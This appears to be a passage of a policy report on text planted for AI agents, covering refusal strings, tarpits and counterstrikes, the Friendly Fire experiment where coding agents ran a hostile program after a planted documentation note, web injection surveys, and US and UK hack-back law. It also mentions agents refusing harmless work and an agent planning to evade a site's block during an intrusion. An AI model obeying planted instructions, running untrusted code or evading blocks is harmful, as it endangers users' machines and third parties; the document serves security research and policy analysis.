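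Spyware authors use the method too. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* describes a program for Macs that contains 38 fake system messages meant to make an AI tool abandon its analysis. SentinelLABS links the program with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea. These cases show that attackers try the method, and Cohen's tests show that it can stop some models, but neither shows how many packages have slipped past a company's scanner because of it.

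### What published refusal strings add

Tracebit put its tested refusal strings on GitHub in July 2026, after these samples had appeared, so malware authors didn't need Tracebit to get the idea. But copying the strings could save them some testing of their own. Cohen's sample failed to stop DeepSeek, whereas Tracebit had found strings that stopped DeepSeek and several other models even when the prompt was already long.

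Publishing the strings also helps people who run scanners. A scanner can search a file for a known string, encoded or not, before the file reaches a model, and report any package that contains it. It can't do this for a string that an attacker has kept private. Publication may therefore help companies that update their scanners, but it is likely to hurt those that installed a simple AI check and never updated it. Tracebit could have kept most of the benefit by giving the strings to scanner developers and model providers first, although strings that companies plant in their own systems won't stay secret for long.

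Copies of a refusal string can also do harm where nobody planted them as a trap. Google found that most of the text matched by a simple search for injections was teaching material, such as security articles and research papers. A good model can often tell that an article is quoting an instruction, but this may not protect an agent from a refusal string because, as Cohen explains, the safeguard evaluates the whole input. An assistant that reads a news story or bug report containing the full string could stop as it would at a decoy. Writers can avoid this by describing the strings without reproducing them.

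### Friendly Fire

In an experiment called Friendly Fire, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, tested what happens when coding agents check other people's code for security problems. AI companies advertise this use, and a careful developer might well ask for such a check before adopting a new library.

The researchers took a copy of geopy, a free Python library for looking up locations, and added a hostile program and some ordinary-looking files. A short note in the project's documentation recommended running a security check that would start the program. The library never used any of these files. They then asked an agent to perform security testing on the folder.

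The researchers used Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Both tools ran in a mode where an AI classifier decides which commands are safe enough to run without asking the user. All four models ran the hostile program without asking, which let the researchers run code on the machine. The attack was built for Sonnet 4.6 and worked on the other three without changes.

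In some runs Sonnet 5 recognised that the added files weren't part of the real geopy, and in others Opus 4.8 noticed that the program didn't match its supposed source code, but both still ran the program. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the project contained a prompt injection, neither found one.

The AI Now Institute says that it repeated the attacks "numerous times, with success", but gives no success rate, so the result shows that current agents can fall for such a note but not how often they do. The researchers stopped once their code ran and didn't try to escape from a sandbox. A user who had to approve each command could have refused, though AI Now argues that people who see many requests soon approve them by habit.

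Claude Code flagged jqwik's blunt order to delete code, but it followed a polite suggestion that looked like normal advice from a maintainer. AI Now concludes that developers can't fix this weakness within the model, and advises against letting any agent that can run arbitrary code read untrusted material. Following that advice strictly would mean giving up much of what people use coding agents for, including installing and testing new libraries. Four successful attacks don't prove that all future models will be vulnerable, but David C of the NCSC identified the same design problem.

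### Whether planted text makes agents worse for everyone

Planted text on public websites and in shared code may cause collateral harm by making agents refuse harmless work, raising the cost of running them, leading them to distrust good documentation, and pushing developers to install filters that also discard legitimate text.

Cohen's tests support the premise about refusals, as does the experience of Hugging Face's responders, whose models refused to analyse real attack data even though nobody had planted a refusal string. Neither shows that refusals are becoming more common on ordinary web pages. The survey by Khodayari and colleagues doesn't establish this either, because a refusal string may contain none of the phrases they searched for. Developers could also make the problem worse by training models to stop whenever a page looks suspicious, because an agent would then abandon a harmless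 page that discusses injections.

In one experiment, models obeyed fewer injections when they received a page with its structure intact, which helped them detect that the planted text was hidden. But keeping the structure makes pages longer, and some models ran out of room and produced no usable answer.

| Page format | Injection obeyed | Model failed to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
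| Snapshot of the page as a browser shows it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Switching from plain text to snapshots cut obeyed injections by 2.8 percentage points and raised failures by the same amount. Every page in the test contained an injection, but almost no ordinary page does. If ordinary pages were as long as those in the test, the switch would prevent about 0.2 obeyed injections per million pages (8 × 0.028) and cause 28,000 failures. The switch would make no sense for a tool that only writes summaries, but it could be reasonable for an agent that controls a company's servers, where one obeyed injection might be a disaster. Models that can read longer pages would fail less often.

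The premise about documentation rests mainly on Friendly Fire. A real project might well include a note asking contributors to run a security check, and an agent that learns to ignore such notes will do worse work on honest projects, where it may skip the right tests or ask its user about every setup step. The experiment shows why developers might teach agents to be this wary, but doesn't measure whether they have. Some honest website owners would also be affected, because Google found sites with planted text asking AI tools to include useful context in their summaries, and an agent that disregards all such text would leave that context out.

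Khodayari and colleagues searched the Common Crawl data for a set of phrases and found 27,860 matching passages, of which only 12,075 were real injections. A filter that deleted every match would have removed 15,785 harmless passages, more than half of the matches. Google also found that most of its early matches were harmless. It had Gemini and human reviewers sort them, which took more work but let it keep the harmless ones.

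The loss would mostly affect security teaching and research, because that is where people quote injections. A security analyst who asks an assistant how an attack works could get an answer based only on the few articles that don't quote it.

These harms are real, but the web survey suggests that they are small for most readers so far. Traps against hacking agents account for little of the planted text it found. Website owners who want to stop scrapers plant far more, and would presumably continue if every security company stopped selling counter-injections. Shared code is a greater concern, because a single package can reach thousands of projects and agents read its code while they have permission to change files.

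### Replies to the argument

People who defend planting text can argue that hostile injections are already common, so developers have to protect agents anyway. This argument is more convincing for code than for web pages. Criminals and at least one group aligned with North Korea have put text aimed at AI tools into malware, so scanners have to handle it whether or not honest programmers plant text too. On web pages, the survey found only 13 attempts to extract secrets and 157 destructive commands. But an agent that can run commands needs protection even if only one page in a million is hostile, so the number of harmless injections hardly changes what its developer must build.

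The reply omits one way defenders can make scanners less accurate. Cohen advises treating any text that tries to manipulate a scanner as a warning sign, whatever the scanner concludes. That rule works well only while honest authors seldom write such text. jqwik contained an injection but no malware in the usual sense, and every similar protest would add a false alarm. After enough false alarms, a scanner's users may start to ignore the warning, and real malware would be easier to miss. Website injections are already a poor sign of malice, since site operators write most of them.

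Another reply is that exposure pushes developers to harden their agents, and some evidence supports it. Commercial models followed far fewer of the web injections than small ones did, and AI Now notes that Anthropic issued three patches in six months for attacks that used Claude Code's configuration files. Developers do seem to address known flaws that have a clear fix. But Friendly Fire is evidence that this has limits, since the same attack worked on models from two companies. AI Now says neither company's disclosure policy covered the attack, which gives them less reason to treat it as a flaw they must fix.

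Gavish (2026), a member of Google's security staff, writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Developers may have to keep hardening agents for as long as people invent new wording, so planted text would keep causing harm even if each round made agents somewhat better at resisting it.

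Developers can also learn about weaknesses without anyone harming users. AI Now published the Friendly Fire files with a harmless program in place of the hostile one, and told Anthropic and OpenAI what it had found. Both companies could test their agents on those files. A trap in a real library or on a public page is somewhat more realistic, but its author may never hear which agents it affected or tell their developers. Text planted to put pressure on large AI companies would also do the most harm to people who use small models, which were the most likely to obey it. These people often can't afford a better model or need to keep their data on their own computers.

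### Telling agents apart without harming them

Website owners who want to keep some agents out have better tools than planted instructions. The oldest is robots.txt, which has been in use since the 1990s and became a formal internet standard in 2022. A crawler can read its rules before fetching anything else, and obeying them doesn't cause anyone to lose work. But compliance is voluntary, and Khodayari and colleagues cite research showing that agents built on language models don't always comply.

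Their survey also suggests that many operators want to address AI visitors but lack an agreed way to do it. About half of the injections were in HTTP headers, and most of those used a header called X-AI. No standard defines how an agent should respond to it. Many operators used it to give agents nonsensical orders, but it could also state a rule that an honest agent could follow, such as a ban on copying the page. The researchers call for access rules that machines can read and websites can enforce, and question whether robots.txt is enough.

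Signed identity deals with the problem that any program can claim to be any other. The company behind an agent publishes one of a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the other secret. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature against the published one. A valid signature proves which company's key signed the request, but not that the agent's user means well.

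Adoption of signed agent requests has begun, mostly among large companies. In 2025 OpenAI started signing requests from its ChatGPT agent, and Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, started checking such signatures. An open-source agent running on someone's laptop usually doesn't sign its requests, so a website that treats every unsigned visitor as hostile would shut out many honest people.

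Signatures could reduce the harm from traps even if criminals never sign their agents' requests. A company could give a testing firm's agents a key and set its decoys so that a valid signature triggers only an alert. A stolen key would give an intruder the same protection, so the company should cancel the key when the test ends. Signing wouldn't have identified OpenAI's agents during the Hugging Face intrusion, since they worked partly from a stranger's container and had no reason to sign.

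Plain blocking is the simplest method and is already widespread. The server refuses requests from known crawlers, limits how many pages a visitor can fetch, or requires a login. In July 2025 Cloudflare began asking new customers whether to admit AI crawlers, with blocking as the default. Google notes that Common Crawl skips sites with login walls or rules against crawling, so the injection surveys miss many of the sites that block crawlers.

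Blocking can shut out the wrong visitor, such as a researcher or a blind person who uses an agent to read pages aloud. But the visitor can see the error and complain, and nothing on their computer changes. A determined attacker can get around a block by using other people's internet connections, as one of OpenAI's agents planned to do after Hugging Face blocked its proxies. In that case, the website is no worse off than if it had planted a string that the attacker's model ignored.

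These methods help less with shared code, because the package is already on the user's computer, so there is no website visit to block and no request to sign. An author who objects to AI agents can publish a rule against them in the documentation or in a file that coding tools read for project instructions. But such files are risky for agents to follow, because AI Now made its attack work through them too and suspects that agents trust them more than other text.

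An agent could respect an author's wishes more safely by following instructions in such a file only when they limit what it does, for example by telling it to stop and inform the user about a rule. Instructions to run a program or delete a file would need the user's approval. Attackers could abuse even this by telling a scanner to stop reading their malware, so a scanner should instead report the request to a person and keep the package out until someone has checked it.

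## Hack-back law applied to planted text

In the United States, a private company may not break into another computer, even one that is attacking it. Aspen Digital's *So You Want to Hack Back* calls a blanket prohibition the prevailing view. But Congress wrote the main statutes before anyone planted text for AI agents, and no court appears to have ruled on defensive prompt injections. How these settled bans apply to planted text is therefore mostly a matter of interpretation.

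### Unauthorized access and damage

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), passed in 1986, is the main federal law against hacking. Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* lists seven categories of prohibited conduct, and two of them matter most for a trap. The access offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information from it. The damage offence, as worded in VictimLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 1030* (2018), applies to anyone who "knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and as a result intentionally damages a protected computer without authorization. Almost any machine connected to the internet is a protected computer, and damage means any impairment of the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. This offence doesn't require access, but the related offences of reckless and accidental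 damage apply only to someone who intentionally accessed the machine without authorization.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has no exception for victims who defend themselves. Authorization must come from someone entitled to give it, so a defender who enters a criminal's own laptop breaks the same rule as one who enters a clinic's hijacked server. The Justice Department's 2018 guidance for victims of computer crime advises them not to enter or damage a system that seems to be involved in an attack, partly because attackers often work from compromised machines and the victim may harm another victim.

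People who suffer damage or loss can also sue. They usually have to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year, but the cost of investigating and repairing a system counts toward that total. The dental clinic in the earlier example, whose server the furniture shop entered, could reach $5,000 by hiring an investigator for a few days.

### What the 2015 Act permits

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets a private company operate a "defensive measure" on its own systems to protect its rights or property, "notwithstanding any other provision of law", according to the text published by GovInfo. With written consent, the company can do the same on someone else's systems.

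The U.S. Code (2024) defines a defensive measure as an action, technique or other measure that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat to an information system. The definition excludes any measure that "destroys, renders unusable, provides unauthorized access to, or substantially harms" someone else's system. Under the fuller wording in Counsel Stack's *United States Code · Title 6*, the exclusion doesn't apply if the system's owner has consented.

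The 2015 Act's exclusion doesn't create a new crime, but a company whose trap falls within it loses the Act's permission and is subject to the CFAA. The exclusion covers a counterstrike even if it reaches the right criminal, because the counterstrike provides unauthorized access to a system that the defender doesn't own.

The Act probably still permits the milder traps. A company applies a refusal string or a tarpit to its own system, and the trap would fall outside the definition of a defensive measure only if it made someone else's system unusable or substantially harmed it. The Act doesn't define substantial harm. A stopped session probably isn't substantial harm, but a tarpit that occupies a university laboratory's model server for 28 hours might be. The Act's protection against lawsuits covers monitoring a network and sharing threat information, but not operating defensive measures,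 so a company sued over a tarpit would have to rely on the permission itself.

The Act was in force at the end of November 2026 but was due to expire on 11 December. It first expired on 30 September 2025, and lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown and again early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The February extension changed only the expiry date, not the definitions, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026). Congress extended the Act again in September, and on 23 November Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) still gave 11 December as the expiry date. A defence bill passed by the House of Representatives would extend the Act to 2035, but the Senate's version had stalled by the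 time of MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

A lapse of CISA 2015 would remove the clearest legal support for the milder traps. It would not legalise counterstrikes, because the CFAA has no expiry date. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) calls the "notwithstanding" wording critical to companies' confidence that they could act without ruinous lawsuits. Congress renewed the Act retroactively in February, but a company that runs a tarpit during a gap can't count on another retroactive renewal.

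### Whether the defender "accesses" the machine

Most counterstrikes involve access in the ordinary sense, however the connection came about. Once Mantis runs its test command, for example, the defender is issuing commands on someone else's computer. It is an open question whether the defender also gains access when an agent downloads and runs a file that reports the machine's name to the defender and exits, since the defender never types a command there and the agent chose to run the file.

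A defender could argue that planting text isn't access. The text was on the defender's own server, the agent came uninvited, and its operator had left it free to run commands. *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) gives the argument some support. The Supreme Court treated authorization as a gate that is either up or down, and held that a police officer had not violated the CFAA by misusing a database he was entitled to search. A court might find that an operator who lets an agent run whatever it judges useful has left the gate up. Courts also resolve serious doubt about the meaning of a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

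Some legal commentators also question the usual view that any action a victim takes on an attacker's computer violates the CFAA because the attacker never gave permission. An article in Lawfare examines this view using a honeypot scenario.

The best precedent on the other side is *United States v. Morris* (1991), as summarised in EFF's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA)*. Robert Morris released a worm that spread to computers across the country and caused damage. He argued that he had only exceeded the access he was allowed, but the court upheld his conviction for unauthorized access, even though his program had entered the machines rather than Morris himself. A defender could reply that a worm follows fixed instructions, while an agent can refuse. But a person who opens a booby-trapped attachment also makes a choice, and opening it doesn't authorize what the sender concealed. Mantis's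 planted message also conceals its purpose.

The argument that the operator gave permission is weakest when the agent runs on a hijacked machine. An intruder who runs an agent on the clinic's server has no right to use that server, so he can't give the shop permission to use it.

Since the Hugging Face intrusion, lawyers have been considering the reverse problem of who is liable for an attacking agent's actions. Alston & Bird (2026) write that a person who knowingly broke in as those agents did would commit a crime, but that the question becomes more complex when an autonomous agent does it. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, ask whether the agent's developer could be liable under the CFAA. If developers aren't liable for what their agents choose to do, a defender might claim the same protection when an agent chooses to follow planted text. But the access and damage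 offences both depend on intent. OpenAI hadn't told its agents to enter Hugging Face, whereas a defender writes a counterstrike so that an agent will run the code.

Legal writing on prompt injection has mostly been about attackers and researchers. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, by Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, begins with a call by 23 AI experts to protect good-faith testers of AI systems, based partly on uncertainty about the CFAA. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* argues, in the words of its subtitle, that indirect prompt injection "falls through the cracks of cybercrime law". If that is right, the same gap would protect some defenders, including careless ones.

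A court would probably find that an ordinary counterstrike involves access. If a defender plants text instructing an agent to delete something, prosecutors could avoid the dispute over access by charging the damage offence, which depends on what the defender transmitted and intended.

### The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act

The question of access is easier to answer under British law. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain or enable access to a program or data on any computer, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The computer that performs the function can be the defender's own server, and the defender need not have a particular target in mind. A British company that sets a decoy to open connections on whatever machine an agent is using therefore probably commits the offence when the decoy sends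 its text, even if the agent ignores it. No British court appears to have tested this reading on a counter-injection.

Believing that the machine belongs to the attacker wouldn't help the company, because access is unauthorised unless a person entitled to control it has given consent. The company would know that nobody had consented.

Section 3 covers damage. It applies to someone who knowingly does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, intending to impair its operation, hinder access to data or make data less reliable. Recklessness about those results is also enough, and the effect can be temporary. Causing an act counts as doing it, which makes it harder to argue that the agent alone was responsible. The maximum sentence is ten years, compared with two for section 1.

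For bystanders, the biggest difference between US and UK law is how they treat recklessness. In the United States, recklessly damaging a machine is a CFAA offence only if the defender intentionally accessed it without authorization. In the UK, a defender can commit the section 3 offence without accessing the machine, by knowingly taking an unreasonable risk. A defender who knows that attackers hijack other people's servers and still sets a destructive trap would have trouble denying that they knew of the risk.

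*DPP v Lennon* (2006) suggests how a British court might treat a tarpit. Lennon, a teenager, sent about five million emails to his former employer's server. His defence argued that anyone who runs a mail server consents to receiving email. The High Court held that this implied consent does not cover emails sent to disrupt the system. An agent's operator likewise consents to receiving a server's replies, but perhaps not replies designed to keep the agent trapped. The comparison is imperfect because Lennon sent his emails unasked, while a tarpit only answers requests.

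Parliament has not passed an equivalent of the 2015 US Act's permission for defensive measures. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act also makes it an offence to supply a program believing that someone is likely to use it to commit one of the Act's hacking offences. A British company would have to consider this before publishing a working counterstrike tool.

The Act also applies to a foreign defender if the affected computer is in the UK. An American shop could therefore break British law by entering a clinic's server in Leeds. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) notes that most countries have their own computer crime laws, and that even a contract with the US government gives no immunity from them.

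### Four kinds of planted text

The table shows how both countries' laws apply to a refusal string, a tarpit, a counterstrike on a hijacked host, and a destructive instruction like the one in jqwik. It assumes that the defender or author is subject to each law, though German law would matter first in Link's case.

| Planted text | United States | United Kingdom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal string on the defender's own system | Probably lawful while the 2015 Act is in force | Probably lawful, though someone could call a stopped agent an impaired program | Interpretation |
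| Tarpit | Probably lawful unless it substantially harms a third party's system | Riskier, because recklessness is enough and defenders have no special permission | Interpretation |
| Counterstrike on a hijacked host | Unlawful once the defender uses the connection | Unlawful, possibly before the agent obeys | The ban on entry is settled, but how far an agent's choice matters is not |
| Destructive instruction in a library | Probably the damage offence if an agent obeys and the author intended it | Probably the section 3 offence, even if the author was only reckless | Interpretation |

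Of the four, the tarpit has the least certain legal status. If the 2015 Act does not permit it, a US court could look to *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), in which a federal appeals court held that a union's flood of calls and emails could count as damage because it reduced a company's ability to use its systems. The owner of a model server tied up by a tarpit could make the same complaint. The defender would reply that the agent requested every listing, and that the intruder, not the defender, chose to use the owner's server.

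The 2015 Act would not protect Link, because his instruction wasn't a measure against a threat to any system. Users had chosen to run jqwik, but that isn't permission to delete their tests. Suing him would still be difficult. The CFAA bars claims for negligent design of software, so a user would have to prove that Link intended the damage. A developer who quickly restored the tests would also fall far short of the required $5,000 in losses.

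A testing agreement lets the testing firm enter the client's systems, but it doesn't let the client enter the firm's. If the client's counterstrike opens the firm's container, the client has therefore probably accessed it without authorization, unless the firm agreed to that risk in the contract. If the client warned the firm about its traps, the firm may have consented to alerts or delays, but a general warning would be weak evidence that it agreed to a break-in.

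### Proposals to license hack-back

Companies that want the right to strike back have an understandable complaint. The Cipher Brief's *The Forty-Year Cyber Policy Failure Congress Refuses to Address* describes a hypothetical hospital security chief who watches a thief copy the hospital's data. She can document the theft and call the FBI, but she commits a federal crime if she reaches "one hop downstream" to stop the transfer. A homeowner in most states, by contrast, can use deadly force against a burglar. In the Hugging Face intrusion, however, the system one hop downstream could have been a container belonging to an uninvolved Modal customer.

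The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, introduced in 2017 and again in 2019, would have given victims a defence against criminal charges for hacking back. Neither version reached a floor vote. The bill denied the defence to anyone who intentionally entered a hijacked machine remotely, which it called an intermediary computer. Because of the word "intentionally", a defender who mistook a clinic's hijacked server for the attacker's own could argue that he never meant to enter an intermediary.

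In 2026, Senator Mike Lee and Representative Tim Burchett proposed reviving letters of marque, the licences that once let private ships capture enemy vessels. KSL's *Mike Lee runs bill allowing American hackers to target foreign cyberthreats* reports that licensed hackers could keep part of what they seized from foreign targets. This would give them a financial reason to act quickly, and the owner of a hijacked foreign server would have little say.

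President Trump went further than Congress on 12 August 2026, when he signed the memorandum published as the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). It orders the Justice and Homeland Security departments to set up a program in which vetted American companies spy on or disrupt foreign criminal groups under government supervision. This was a reversal. Tom's Hardware's *White House authorizes private companies to launch 'hack-back' cyberattacks* quotes an administration adviser as saying in March, "We're not interested in fighting pirates with pirates." The memorandum leaves the anti-hacking laws unchanged, according to MTPR's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (2026).

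| Proposal | Innocent third parties | Notice to authorities | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act | No defence for intentionally entering an intermediary's computer or destroying other people's data | Notify the FBI and wait for it to acknowledge the notice | Criminal defence only, so affected Americans could still sue |
| Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act | No operations against US citizens or entities | The president or a designated official licenses the hacker beforehand | KSL reports no rule for compensating bystanders |
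| August 2026 program | Stop, limit the effects and notify the government if an operation exceeds its approved limits | Officials approve each operation in writing | Companies may have to post a bond of at least $1 million, but their immunity from lawsuits is unclear |

The memorandum's examples of exceeding those limits all involve Americans or computers in the United States. The duty to stop applies to any activity beyond the approval, so it should still cover a clinic in France whose server was outside the approved operation. But an owner who is harmed gets no right to compensation. The company forfeits the bond for breaking its contract with the government, and the memorandum doesn't provide for paying any of that money to bystanders.

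The CFAA exempts lawfully authorized activity by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but Cooley says it is unclear how far that protects private companies working for them. A company sued by someone it harmed could therefore have to argue in court that the exemption covers it. In *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law asks who would protect companies from liability if an approved operation had unintended effects on third parties' systems. On 15 October, four days after the operating procedures were due, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that protections for participating firms remained unresolved.

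CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* recommends that Congress give participants blanket legal protection and review it after a year. That would encourage companies to join, but if the protection covered civil claims, bystanders could lose the right to sue without receiving any compensation. The government could take on the liability and pay owners whose systems a company damaged by mistake. *Delegating Hacking Back*, a law review article, would instead limit the work to designated contractors with security clearances. That should reduce mistakes, but the law would still need to specify who pays for the damage from any that remain.

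None of these plans fits an automatic counterstrike well. The August program requires officials to review each operation and approve it in writing beforehand, whereas a decoy like Mantis automatically strikes whoever triggers it. Officials could approve a decoy in advance, but they wouldn't know whose machines it would enter. CSIS warns that separating criminal groups from state-backed ones could take months, and the chance to act may be gone by then. Companies in the program can still use other lawful defences without permission, such as a refusal string or a tarpit on their own servers.
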